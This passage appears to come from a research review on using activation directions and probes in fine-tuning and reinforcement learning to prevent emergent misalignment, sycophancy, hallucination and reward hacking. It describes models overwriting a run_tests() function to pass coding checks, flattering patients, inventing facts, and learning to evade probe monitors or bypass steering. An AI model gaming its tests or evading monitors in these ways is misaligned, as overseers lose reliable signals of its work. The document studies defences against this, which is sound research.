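Preventative steering worked in one of these setups even though the usual explanation, that the vector supplies the trait, does not seem to fit. The data were in French, written in a cipher, and the model was supposed to learn French but not the cipher. It could not write the cipher when instructed to, so a vector built from its own responses could hardly have supplied that ability. Perhaps the weights learn the trait only as something that accompanies the added vector, so the trait disappears when the vector is removed. Riché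 and colleagues suggest this kind of conditioning to explain why an adapter trained on an irrelevant trait also had some effect. This explanation is less reassuring because something else might bring the trait back. With inoculation prompting, even a prompt that negates the original instruction can bring it back.

### What removing directions achieves

Nadaf tested removal on Qwen2.5-14B. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf found the directions by having the model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was the same both times, the difference in activations reflected only how the prompt described the speaker. Four unrelated domains, including medicine and code, gave largely overlapping sets of directions.

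Nadaf then removed the shared directions at three layers throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers. Drake and Eberstadt also tried removing directions during training, in models of two other sizes, and misalignment fell in both.

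The narrow behaviour that the data were meant to teach also fell, from 0.902 to 0.000 on Nadaf's scale, so this may be the misleading kind of success that Riché and colleagues warn about. The evidence isn't decisive, because Nadaf's measure of that behaviour also counts badly aligned answers, so anything that improves alignment everywhere will lower it. But reckless advice in one field could well be part of the persona that Nadaf removed.

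The timing of the removal also mattered. When Nadaf removed the directions from an already misaligned model, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. Editing the trained weights did no better. After one such edit, the persona returned at the same steering strength as before.

It is not clear why removal during training works. Removing a direction sets the score along it to zero, which shifts the activations if the score is usually something else. If a model normally scores −4 along an "evil" direction, removing it adds 4, which amounts to preventative steering. Chen, Arditi and colleagues suggested that this explains some of CAFT's success. Casademunt and colleagues later tested the idea by altering the activations as usual while letting gradients flow through the removed directions. This worked almost as well as full CAFT on one of their two models but did nothing on the other, where blocking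 only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. In Nadaf's experiments, preventing the weights from updating along the directions made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%), though those runs also trained fewer of the model's weights.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Directions can also help before training starts, by showing which examples would push a model towards a trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues score each example by its projection difference:

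v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a is the activation, y is the training response to prompt x, and y′ is the model's own response to the same prompt. Subtracting the second term matters because training on an example changes the model little if it would already have answered that way.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this formula approximates a more principled one, the influence function, which estimates how giving an example more weight in training would change some measurement, in this case the score along v. The estimate multiplies the gradient of the score by the inverse of the loss's curvature matrix and by the gradient of the example's loss. Replacing both the curvature matrix and the matrix that describes how learning from one text affects another with the identity leaves only v · ∂L/∂h, which is roughly proportional to the projection difference. Dropping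 y′ as well gives the fastest version, v · a(x, y), which took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the projection difference and about 1,160 for influence functions.

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples from four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. This substantially lowered the model's "evil" score. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. The projection methods did well on bad medical advice and extreme opinions, where the harm is visible in the text. They were much less reliable on mistaken solutions to school maths problems, where an error can contribute to emergent misalignment without looking evil. The version that needed the least compute sometimes failed to find these examples at all.

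Screening can also flag text that does no damage. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced misaligned personas to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not cause emergent misalignment, although fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same content did.

On ordinary data, filtering prevented most of the rise in the evil score without reducing the gain in instruction following. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on a public collection of human-written conversations, which raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When they trained on only the 5% of examples rated safest by the filter that needed the least compute, the model again scored 67 on instruction following, and its evil score was 0.8.

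Bhalla and colleagues did not choose a trait before predicting how training would change a model's responses. They used Dolci, an open preference dataset of about 260,000 response pairs, and a sparse autoencoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B. They grouped the autoencoder's features into clusters and measured how much more often each cluster was active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, within sets of pairs about similar things. They then trained the model with DPO and checked how its responses had changed. The predictions had an R² of 0.9, so they accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes. For predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58.

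The 0.9 is accuracy in predicting changes in autoencoder features on prompts from the same dataset, though Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which announced the work, describes it as accuracy in predicting behaviours. Someone still has to work out what behaviour each cluster represents. Some of these interpretations held up in separate tests. The method indicated that training on Dolci makes models comply with harmful requests, often ones presented as fiction, and standard benchmarks confirmed that DPO made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. It also found that the trained model flatters users who propose nonsensical physics, although its overall sycophancy had barely changed.

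Bhalla and colleagues found problems more easily than they fixed them. They tried to suppress four prompt-specific behaviours, including the physics flattery and inventing web links on sensitive topics. All four declined on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering out the examples of one strange genre of fan fiction did not stop DPO from encouraging it, perhaps because the model learned related things from other examples.

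### The argument from available alternatives

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda's rule is that an intervention has to be harder to get around than the desired change is to learn. This is a fairly low bar when the model can fit the data in another, acceptable way, such as narrow learning in the case of emergent misalignment. When it cannot, the intervention has to withstand all the optimisation that training can apply. Nanda, a co-author of the CAFT paper, thinks CAFT somewhat clears the lower bar.

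The argument applies better to removal than to preventative steering. Removal blocks the way the model would otherwise fit the data and relies on another way being available. Preventative steering makes the data easier to fit, so fine-tuning puts less pressure on the model to work around the intervention, and success depends more on choosing the right vector and strength.

If Nanda is right, interventions should fail when the unwanted trait is what the model is being trained to learn. Wehner and Fritz's toxicity penalty fits this prediction. It had almost no effect, because a model cannot predict toxic comments in a non-toxic way. Nadaf's experiment may show the other possible outcome, in which the intervention prevents the trait but the model does not learn the task.

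Bhalla and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to strengthen refusal during training on Dolci, where many of the preferred responses comply with harmful requests. Adding the refusal direction while the model trained on these responses worked poorly. Afterwards, the direction had less effect on the model, even when they recomputed it from the trained model. They suspect that the model learned to bypass the steering. They then added the direction while the model trained on the rejected responses, many of which were refusals. The added direction accounts for the refusals, so the model learns less from them that refusing is bad, whereas steering on the preferred responses opposes what those responses teach. This worked better and left the refusal direction more usable, although subtracting a concept score from the reward worked better still.

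The problem is weaker when an acceptable solution exists but fits the data slightly less well than the unwanted one. Getting around the intervention would then still lower the loss slightly throughout training, and more steps make this more likely to happen. This could be why misalignment eventually returned in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's long runs. By the same reasoning, a method that looks safe after one pass through the data might fail after several.

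So far the argument explains results better than it predicts them, because nobody has measured in advance how hard the alternative is to learn or how hard the intervention is to get around. One could test it by keeping the intervention fixed and varying only the difficulty of the narrow task. If Nanda is right, the unwanted trait should return as the task gets harder.

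## Directions as rewards

Losses, added vectors and removed directions all act on a model's activations, and the model can sometimes learn to avoid their effects. A reward acts on the model's text instead, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

### How a reward reaches the weights

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y to a given prompt, and let R(y) be the reward for that response. The average reward is

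J = Σ π(y) R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Training needs the gradient of J with respect to the weights. Since ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y),

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

This is the policy gradient. The last form is an average over the policy's own responses, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling rollouts. For each rollout y, ∇log π(y) is the weight change that makes its tokens more probable, as supervised fine-tuning on that text would. A step of reinforcement learning therefore amounts to fine-tuning the policy on its own rollouts, each weighted by its reward.

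The probe affects the update only through the reward R(y), which is a single number. A toxicity penalty moves the activations in a direction set by the probe's weight vector w. The policy gradient has no term that does this, so the activations change only in ways that make the rewarded text more likely.

Adding a constant to every reward has no effect on the expected update, because the probabilities sum to 1, which makes the average of ∇log π(y) zero. Trainers use this fact to reduce noise by sampling several rollouts for the same prompt and subtracting their average reward from each reward. Rollouts above the average then become more likely and those below it less likely. For the same reason, reinforcement learning does not reinforce the uniform shift in scores that can satisfy much of a toxicity penalty.

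The drawback of a reward is that it provides much less information for training than a gradient through a probe. The gradient specifies a change for every entry of the activation, while the reward is a single number for a whole rollout. A reward also applies only to responses that the policy generates, so if the policy never generates a response like "I don't know", no reward can make such responses more frequent.

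Reinforcement learning thus works by selection, and a trainer needs to know which properties of the text it will select. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. An idealised case is simple to work out. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

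π′(y) ∝ π(y) e^(ηR(y))

For small η, the average of any property A then changes by η times the covariance of A and R. Real updates only approximate this, because responses share weights, so changing one response affects others.

To see what the covariance implies, suppose the policy produces each of the four replies from the flattery example equally often, and the reward is the negative of the score along one of the two directions.

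| Reply | Reward from the mean difference | Reward from the logistic weights |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering, long | −15 | −25 |
| Flattering, short | 5 | −25 |
| Plain, long | −5 | 25 |
| Plain, short | 15 | 25 |
| **Covariance with flattery** | −2.5 | −12.5 |
| **Covariance with length** | −5 | 0 |

With the mean difference, training initially selects against length twice as strongly as against flattery, and it favours the short flattering reply over the long plain one. It selects only against flattery when the logistic weights are used. The logistic direction was a poor choice for steering, but this doesn't matter for a reward, which only has to rank texts. The direction that classifies best is therefore the better reward, as long as it still classifies well on the text the policy produces as it changes.

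### What a frozen reader adds

If the probe reads the policy's own activations, the reward depends on the weights θ as well as on the text. The full gradient of the average reward then has a second term:

E[R_θ(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R_θ(y)]

The second term would change how the policy represents a given text. Reinforcement learning normally leaves this term out, but the representation can still shift as a side effect of the update, which changes the reward for the same text.

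Freezing the reader makes the second term zero. The reward is then d·h₀(y), where h₀ is the reader's activation, so the same text gets the same reward throughout training. The best policy under a KL penalty also stays fixed, because it depends only on the starting model and the reward. If the reader changed along with the policy, the best policy would change during training.

A frozen reader classifies only text, so it cannot detect anything about the policy that leaves no trace in the text. For example, if the policy learns a new fact during training and then lies about it, the original model may not detect the lie. The policy may also find text that misleads the reader, as happened in experiments described later.

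Ordinary reward models work in much the same way. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the language model as the agent and the reward model as the environment that reacts to its answers. The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, and its reward r = w·h is also a linear score. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, with the loss

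−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) = −log σ(w·(h⁺ − h⁻))

Training only w and freezing the rest of the model would be logistic regression on differences between activations, and w would be a concept direction for "people prefer this". Such a direction combines everything that people tend to prefer, which often includes being agreed with.

### Subtracting sycophancy from a reward model

An early attempt to correct this used a second direction inside the reward model. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to recognise sycophantic responses, and subtracted its score from the reward:

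R̂(y) = R(y) − λS(y)

S is the probe's output before the sigmoid, so it is positive for sycophantic responses and negative for others. To choose λ, they had a model write 32 comments on each of a set of poems, then set λ so that the subtracted term varied three-quarters as much across these comments as the original reward did. The original reward therefore still counted for more.

The probe's training set had only about 400 examples, designed to separate sycophancy from agreement. In the first part, a user states an opinion on a debatable question, and agreeing counts as sycophantic. A probe trained on these examples alone learned to penalise any agreement. In the second part, the user says whether a film review is positive or negative, and agreeing counts as sycophantic only when the user is wrong. The remaining examples were open questions and comments on poems. At layer 16, the probe was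 94% accurate on held-out examples, and it also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers about politics, a subject missing from its training data.

Papadatos and Freedman tested the new reward with best-of-N sampling instead of training a policy on it. OpenChat-3.5 wrote N responses to each prompt, and they kept the one with the highest reward. Like reinforcement learning, this favors high-reward responses, but it is a gentler test because it can make any particular response at most N times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit.

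To measure sycophancy, they asked the model to comment on each poem three times: once neutrally, once after the user said "I really like the poem", and once after the user expressed dislike. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The positivity gap is the share of poems that got a more positive comment than the neutral one when the user liked the poem, minus the share that did when the user disliked it. For Starling-LM, a chat model trained by reinforcement learning, these shares were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 percentage points.

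They tested two reward models. With the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM, selecting by the original reward widened the gap as N rose to 32, while selecting by the corrected reward narrowed it. With the smaller Starling-RM, which didn't have the fault the correction was meant to fix, the original reward already narrowed the gap, and the corrected reward narrowed it further.

The poem test resembled the probe's training data, which included comments on other poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. The non-sycophantic comments in that data were also neutral in tone, so the probe may partly reward neutrality. A model that learned to comment blandly on every poem would have a small positivity gap without being more candid. Papadatos and Freedman left the study of the trade-off between controlling sycophancy and preserving performance to future work.

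### Rewarding a model for repairing its own errors

Prasad and colleagues went further and trained a policy on probe rewards. They targeted hallucination, meaning invented or false claims, because avoiding it is hard to reward in the usual way. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but checking a claim about someone's biography takes a web search, and reinforcement learning needs millions of checks. They ran the searches once, trained probes to predict the results, and used the probes as the reward.

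The researchers started with about 20,000 questions requiring long factual answers, on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemma-3-12B-IT wrote four answers to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted about 5 million claims from the answers and checked them against the web. It found support for 65% of them, judged 23% false or unsupported, and left the rest undecided. For each bad claim, Gemma wrote a short intervention that maintained, corrected or retracted it, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

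Four probes learned to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. The first finds the stretches of text that contain claims, and the second estimates whether each claim is false. The other two grade corrections and retractions.

None of these probes is a single direction. The one that finds claims is a small four-layer transformer. The other three use attention with 8 to 32 heads, each of which computes

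Σ aₜvₜ, with aₜ = softmax(q·kₜ)

Here kₜ and vₜ are linear functions of the normalised activation at token t, and q is a learned vector. The attention weights aₜ depend on the activations, so the probe can concentrate on the few words that matter, such as a name or date. If the weights were fixed, the probe would be close to a linear probe that averages over tokens. The results therefore support using a model's internals as a reward, but they do not show that one vector would have been enough.

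In each training batch, the policy answered 32 questions 16 times each. A frozen copy of the original model read the answers, and the first two probes flagged claims whose estimated probability of being false was at least 0.7. For each of 1,024 flagged claims, the policy wrote 32 interventions, or 32,768 in total. The frozen copy read these too, and the third or fourth probe scored them.

A probe that detects successful corrections has no reason to detect bad writing. Prasad and colleagues therefore also used the frozen copy as an ordinary judge, which answered questions about the text in words. The reward was in essence

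legible × substantive × probe score

where the judge sets the first two factors to 0 or 1. "Substantive" means that the intervention identifies the error specifically and, in a correction, supplies a replacement. In practice, illegible text earned −0.2, and a decision to maintain the claim earned nothing. Finally, they subtracted the average reward of the 32 interventions on the same claim. The policy thus learned which of its own attempts to repair a claim worked best, and claims that were easier to repair gained no advantage.

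Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so they scaled down the reward for retractions and subtracted an adjustable amount, λ, from it. After each batch, λ rose if retractions made up more than 40% of the interventions and fell if they made up less. Measurements during the 360 training steps suggest that this mattered. The table shows what happened to false claims the monitor had caught, averaged over three runs.

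| Training step | Correctly fixed | Correctly retracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% |
| 96 | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% |

The policy first learned to retract claims, and it made corrections less often than before training. Successful corrections increased only later, presumably because λ had made retraction less rewarding. Without that adjustment, the policy might have kept retracting claims instead of correcting them.

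### Where the 58% reduction came from

The best version of the system had 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model on 999 new questions. That figure reflects both the trained policy and a monitor that runs while the policy writes. In this version, when the monitor flags a claim, the policy writes 32 possible interventions and the probes help choose one. The system inserts that intervention into the answer, and the policy continues from there.

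Prasad and colleagues divided the reduction in false claims into three parts. The first came from the trained policy, which wrote fewer false claims even without interventions. The second came from inserting interventions into an answer, which made the text that followed more accurate. The third was the false claims that the interventions corrected, minus the correct claims they made false. The table gives each part in percentage points.

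| System | Policy's own writing | Interventions in context | Repaired claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with monitor | 0 | 25.9 | 5.0 | 30.9 |
| Trained policy, interventions kept out of the answer | 10.0 | 0 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| Trained policy, interventions inserted | 10.0 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 56.6 |
| Same, choosing from 32 interventions | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.5 | 58.0 |

The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained policy made about 15.8. With interventions in the answer, the number fell to 9.6, or about 7.4 after counting repairs.

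The untrained model achieved a 31% reduction with the same monitor and no reinforcement learning. The fairest measure of what training added is the difference between the first and third rows, since neither involves choosing from 32 interventions. That difference is about 26 points. The policy's own writing accounts for 10 of them, the effect of interventions on later text for 9, and better repairs for 7.

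The 10 points are the part most relevant to changing a model's behaviour through training, because they remain when the monitor is switched off. They are a side effect, since the reward scored only the interventions and did not directly reward the policy for writing fewer false claims. Training the policy to check its own claims seems to have made it somewhat less likely to write false ones.

The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce its errors by making fewer claims. With interventions inserted, the number fell to about 59. Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's in 50.9% of comparisons, so their overall quality hardly changed. Most standard benchmark scores moved by a point or less, though MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

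The reward made the policy worse at standing by correct claims that the monitor had flagged by mistake. Maintaining a flagged claim earned nothing, while any clear and specific correction or retraction earned at least 0.1, before the adjustments for retractions, if its type matched what the policy had said it would do. The untrained model stood by wrongly flagged claims 38% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the trained policy. The monitor makes only about one such mistake per answer, and the 58% already takes the damage into account, but a less accurate monitor would make this policy much worse. Better probes for grading corrections would not have fixed the problem, because it comes from the rule for combining scores.

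Inserted interventions also derailed about 3% of answers. In one, the policy was discussing a real Supreme Court case when it wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then repeatedly returned to the subject and retracted what it had written.

Gemini supplied the labels for training the probes and also graded the final answers. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes can learn the mistake and the evaluation will not reveal it. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to limit this problem. They also found that the reward probes ranked interventions about equally well when applied to the trained policy's activations, which is relevant to how stable such probes are under training.

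### Whether the activations were needed

A frozen reader can be useful if its activations contain information that is hard to get by asking it. To test this, Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma model, with no further training, write up to 256 interventions for each flagged claim. They then compared using probes to choose among the interventions with using Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10. With a single intervention, the model fixed or retracted 17% of the false claims. Choosing from 256 raised this to 22% with the model's own grades and 34% with the probes. In an earlier version of the project, training a policy on the model's own grades made it hallucinate more.

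The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of interventions graded with web searches, while the judge had only a prompt. Some of their lead must come from those labels. But the labels were much less useful for ordinary supervised training. Fine-tuning Gemma on the same correction data raised the share of errors it fixed by only 2 to 4 points. The team describes this as an early experiment and did not pursue it.

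The practical reason to use probes is that they cost less. Unlike toxicity in Wehner and Fritz's experiment, the truth of a claim often cannot be judged from its words, so checking it without a probe requires an expensive search. Scoring the first 300 steps with probes took $3,818 of computing time, whereas Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064. These figures exclude the labels needed to train the probes. At the same price per request, the searches for those labels would cost roughly $60,000, if Gemini checked each claim twice, in batches of ten, and graded every intervention once. With labels included, the probes would still cost less than a fifth as much for a single run, and the saving would grow with every further run that used them.

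### Rewards closer to a single direction

Other work uses rewards that are nearer to one vector. A forum post, *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl*, describes training Qwen3.5-4B on school maths problems with features from a sparse autoencoder. Each feature's strength is a linear score with a threshold, so this is almost a concept direction. The policy received one reward for a correct final answer and another at every token, based on the features active there. A reward of this kind changes the policy gradient to

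E[Σ Aₜ ∇log π(yₜ | earlier tokens)]

where Aₜ is the credit given to token t. The features can therefore favour particular steps in a solution, where an ordinary reward treats every token of the rollout alike.

Accuracy rose from 64% to 83%. Part of that gain may come from the reward for correct answers, so the more informative comparison is with a version that used the same features to score whole solutions, which reached 76%. The post reports that MMLU did not fall and that the rate of reward hacking on a test was within the original model's margin of error. Accuracy did not improve during the first 232 steps, and the whole gain came in the 168 steps after the learning rate was tripled.

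Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to take any direction from a second model as input and write text that strongly activates that direction. The only reward was the cosine similarity between the direction and the second model's activations on the text. A trained version of Qwen3.6-27B could activate 89% of sparse-autoencoder features that it had not seen in training. It also matched directions taken from new text better than a search through existing text did.

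Feng wants to find out what directions mean, but the result also matters for training. Feng shows that reinforcement learning can find high-scoring text for most directions, including text that a researcher would be unlikely to find in a dataset. Before using a direction as a reward, a trainer could use a model trained this way to check what kind of text scores highest. If the highest-scoring text for an "honesty" direction is mostly obedient answers, a policy trained on that direction will probably learn obedience.

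## Directions as penalties against reward hacking

Prasad and colleagues' probes replaced a resource-intensive grader. Many other tasks have a grader that is easy to run, such as a set of tests for a program, but the policy can learn to exploit it. The trainer can then use a concept direction only to flag rollouts that look like reward hacking, and penalise or discard them. The grader still supplies the rest of the reward.

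### What a penalty does within a group

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of rollouts for each prompt, and the trainer compares them only with one another. If the rewards in a group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the group-normalised advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ

The update weights each rollout by its advantage instead of its reward. Prasad and colleagues also subtracted the group's average, but dividing by σ is an extra step that changes how penalties work.

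*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses a coding task in which a program earns a reward of 0.5 if it compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests. The grader runs the tests by calling a function named run_tests(), which a program can replace by defining its own function with the same name.

Suppose the policy writes four programs for one problem. One solves it, one is wrong but passes by overwriting the tests, and two fail. Their rewards are 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The first two programs get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1, so training encourages the hack as much as the correct solution.

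A trainer who detects the hack can discard it before computing the mean and standard deviation, or subtract a penalty from its reward. The table shows the resulting advantages. In the last column, the honest attempt also fails, so the group contains one hack and three failures.

| What the trainer does with the hack | Honest solution | Hack | Each failure | Hack, if no program solves the problem |
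|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.73 |
| Discards it | +1.41 | – | −0.71 | – |
| Subtracts 3 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Subtracts 6 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.73 |

Discarding a hack does not directly make hacking less likely. Hacking can become rarer only if other rollouts become more common. A penalty of 3 cancels the hack's reward from the tests, so the hack gets the same reward as an ordinary failure. When no program solves the problem, all four rewards are then equal. In that case the penalty has no more effect than discarding the hack, and a larger one is needed to discourage hacking.

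Dividing by σ also magnifies tiny differences. If all four programs fail and a monitor subtracts 0.01 from one reward, that program gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a hack with 6 subtracted. On hard problems, a penalty that varies with the monitor's score can therefore become the only thing the policy learns from.

Monitors also make mistakes. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns an average reward of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns 0.5 + 3p − 0.1 × 3, or 0.2 + 3p. Wong and colleagues estimate the honest average at about 1.25, because the policy solves roughly 35% of problems around the time hacking starts to rise quickly. But GRPO compares programs written for the same problem, and hacking still earns more reward on average on any problem that the policy solves less than 20% of the time.

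### The LeetCode experiments

The team first tried such penalties in 2025, training Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard exercises from the programming site LeetCode. The prompt mentioned run_tests() by name but didn't say that a program could replace it. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It usually found the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps, and by step 200 it hacked in 79% of its answers to test problems. In another 14% it solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway.

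The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a logistic-regression probe flagged a program, and hacking fell to 0%. The probe was right about only 80% of the programs written during training. For comparison, they made a 90% accurate artificial monitor by flipping 10% of the true labels at random. Hacking averaged 15% with this monitor, even though it was more accurate than the probe.

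One possible explanation is that the probe picks up something that comes before a hack, such as a plan to cheat, but the evidence for this is weak. Each condition had only three runs, in most runs the model hacked either heavily or hardly at all, and the 15% came from a single bad run. Even if one run in three normally goes bad, three runs in a row will all be good about 30% of the time.

The two accuracies are not comparable either. Runs with the probe penalty contained at most three hacks each, among about 50,000 programs. Nearly all of the probe's mistakes were therefore false alarms, so its 80% accuracy is almost no evidence of how many hacks it would have caught.

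The follow-up work, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), used more environments, including medical conversations in which flattering the patient earns partial credit. With the best interventions, models performed about as well as models trained without a loophole, and hacking did not rise significantly. The paper also warns about imperfect monitors and how much runs vary.

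Wong and colleagues then repeated the coding experiment with ten runs per condition and 400 steps, and the results were much less encouraging. With a simple penalty from a probe, the model still hacked in most runs. The trained models also solved slightly fewer problems than the model had before training.

The main difference seems to be the probes' training data. The 2025 probe's examples came from models that had already learned this loophole and two similar ones. The new probe's examples showed deception and sycophancy in general, and at its usual threshold it caught only 51% of coding hacks. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs, it suppressed hacking again, both in repeats of those runs and in new ones, though on a somewhat easier set of problems. The 2025 result thus seems to depend on having examples of the hack one wants to prevent.

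Each of the 2026 probes passes the activations through a small neural network and uses attention to combine the tokens, so none of them is a single direction. Wong and colleagues chose this design because logistic probes on averaged or final activations were very sensitive to response length, which tends to change during training.

Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Policies trained against real monitors learned to evade them, but the artificial monitors' errors were random, so there was no pattern for a policy to learn.

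Easier problems also reduced hacking, as the arithmetic above suggests. Without a monitor, all ten runs hacked on the standard problems, 20% of which the model could initially solve. On an easier set, where it could initially solve 49%, six of ten runs hacked. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made almost no difference, so the other four runs were not just slower to find the loophole.

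### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues' other two environments involve hacks that are harder to define. In one, a patient asks a medical question and suggests an answer, which is wrong half the time. The policy earns a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the patient is wrong. In the other, the policy writes short biographies and gets too much reward for including many facts, so it learns to invent them.

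A simple probe penalty failed in both tasks. The researchers then lowered the probe's threshold, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and discarded flagged rollouts instead of penalising them. In the medical task, hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while the rate of correct advice fell by only 1.2 points.

This is surprising because the medical probe was poor. It had an AUC of 0.65, and at the lower threshold it flagged 75% of the sycophantic answers in a test set but also 48% of the others. Many more false alarms are tolerable when flagged answers are discarded than when they are penalised, because discarding a good answer wastes some training data, while penalising it teaches the policy to avoid it. The easier problems also account for part of the improvement.

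The same changes lowered hacking by only 9 points in the biography task. The probe detected 68% of hacks in the data the researchers used to set its threshold, but only about 30% of those that appeared when hacking began rising quickly. Hacking fell by 86.2 points when a more capable language model judged the text itself, with a lower threshold and easier subjects.

The conference version of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reported that better designs cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The November 2026 version finds only that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training, and that none fully removed it without some loss of performance.

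### Penalising or discarding

Discarding worked with medical advice but is less reliable on the coding task. In the 2025 experiments, one run in three hacked when the trainer discarded the rollouts that the probe flagged, while none hacked with the penalty. Discarding also failed in four of Wong and colleagues' ten runs, even though perfect labels allowed the trainer to remove every hack.

The labels were perfect only for a narrow definition, which counted a program as a hack if it overwrote the tests, passed its own version of them and did not solve the problem. Programs that overwrote the tests but failed their own version did not count as hacks. Neither did programs that overwrote the tests and also solved the problem, so these stayed in the training data with a full reward of 3.5. Rewarding these programs reinforced overwriting, and both they and real hacks became more common. A penalty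 resists this better because it pushes against everything hacks have in common, including overwriting the tests.

Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend discarding flagged responses when the monitor is a probe, because discarding gives the policy less information about how to satisfy the probe. They use a low threshold so that this also removes many attempted hacks.

Another remedy is to train the monitor to recognise attempts to cheat. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 coding sessions from Qwen3-8B and labelled each by whether the model had tried to cheat, even if it failed. Where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful cheating had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65 for detecting attempts, so some usually ranked attempts as more honest than honest programs. Training on attempts raised the AUCs to 0.96 or more.

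One of their monitors is close to a single direction. It computes a linear score at each token from the normalised activations of two layers, and averages the eight highest scores. Jiang and colleagues used this monitor and a similar one with attention as penalties during GRPO. A program that passed the visible tests earned 1, and the trainer subtracted the monitor's score, between 0 and 1, times a weight. They report results for several weights:

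| Weight of the penalty | Cheating among passing programs | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82–91% | 5–8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 2–3% | 29–32% |
| 10 | 1–5% | 27–31% |

At a penalty weight of 0.5, a cheat that the monitor detects with certainty still earns 0.5, which is more than an honest failure earns. At a weight of 1, the penalty can at most cancel the reward for cheating, leaving it equal to an honest failure. Cheating persisted at first at this weight, but it fell to zero when Jiang and colleagues continued training to step 360. At weights above 1, the penalty for a cheat detected with certainty is larger than the reward.

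"Honest" here means only that the program did not cheat. Many honest programs passed the visible tests but had other bugs. With the penalty, only 16–17% of attempts were both honest and correct on hidden tests, though this is much higher than the 3–6% without it. The prompts also told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary, so the penalty was working against an instruction.

Penalties can also be too strong. When Wong and colleagues used a penalty proportional to the probe's score, with a maximum of twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs ended up producing useless answers, such as a function that simply returns its input. If the monitor penalises nearly every answer in a group, a useless program that escapes the penalty ranks above a serious attempt that fails and is penalised.

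### A shortcut direction from ordinary sentences

The probes so far needed examples of cheating or deception from language models. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, needed only 60 pairs of sentences, none of them about coding. In one pair, both sentences describe a metric that rewards closing support tickets, but the first ends with the conclusion that one can score well by closing them without fixing anything, and the second with the conclusion that one should fix the problem. The "shortcut" direction is the mean difference between the activations at the last tokens of the two kinds of sentence, in layers 60% to 75% of the way through the model.

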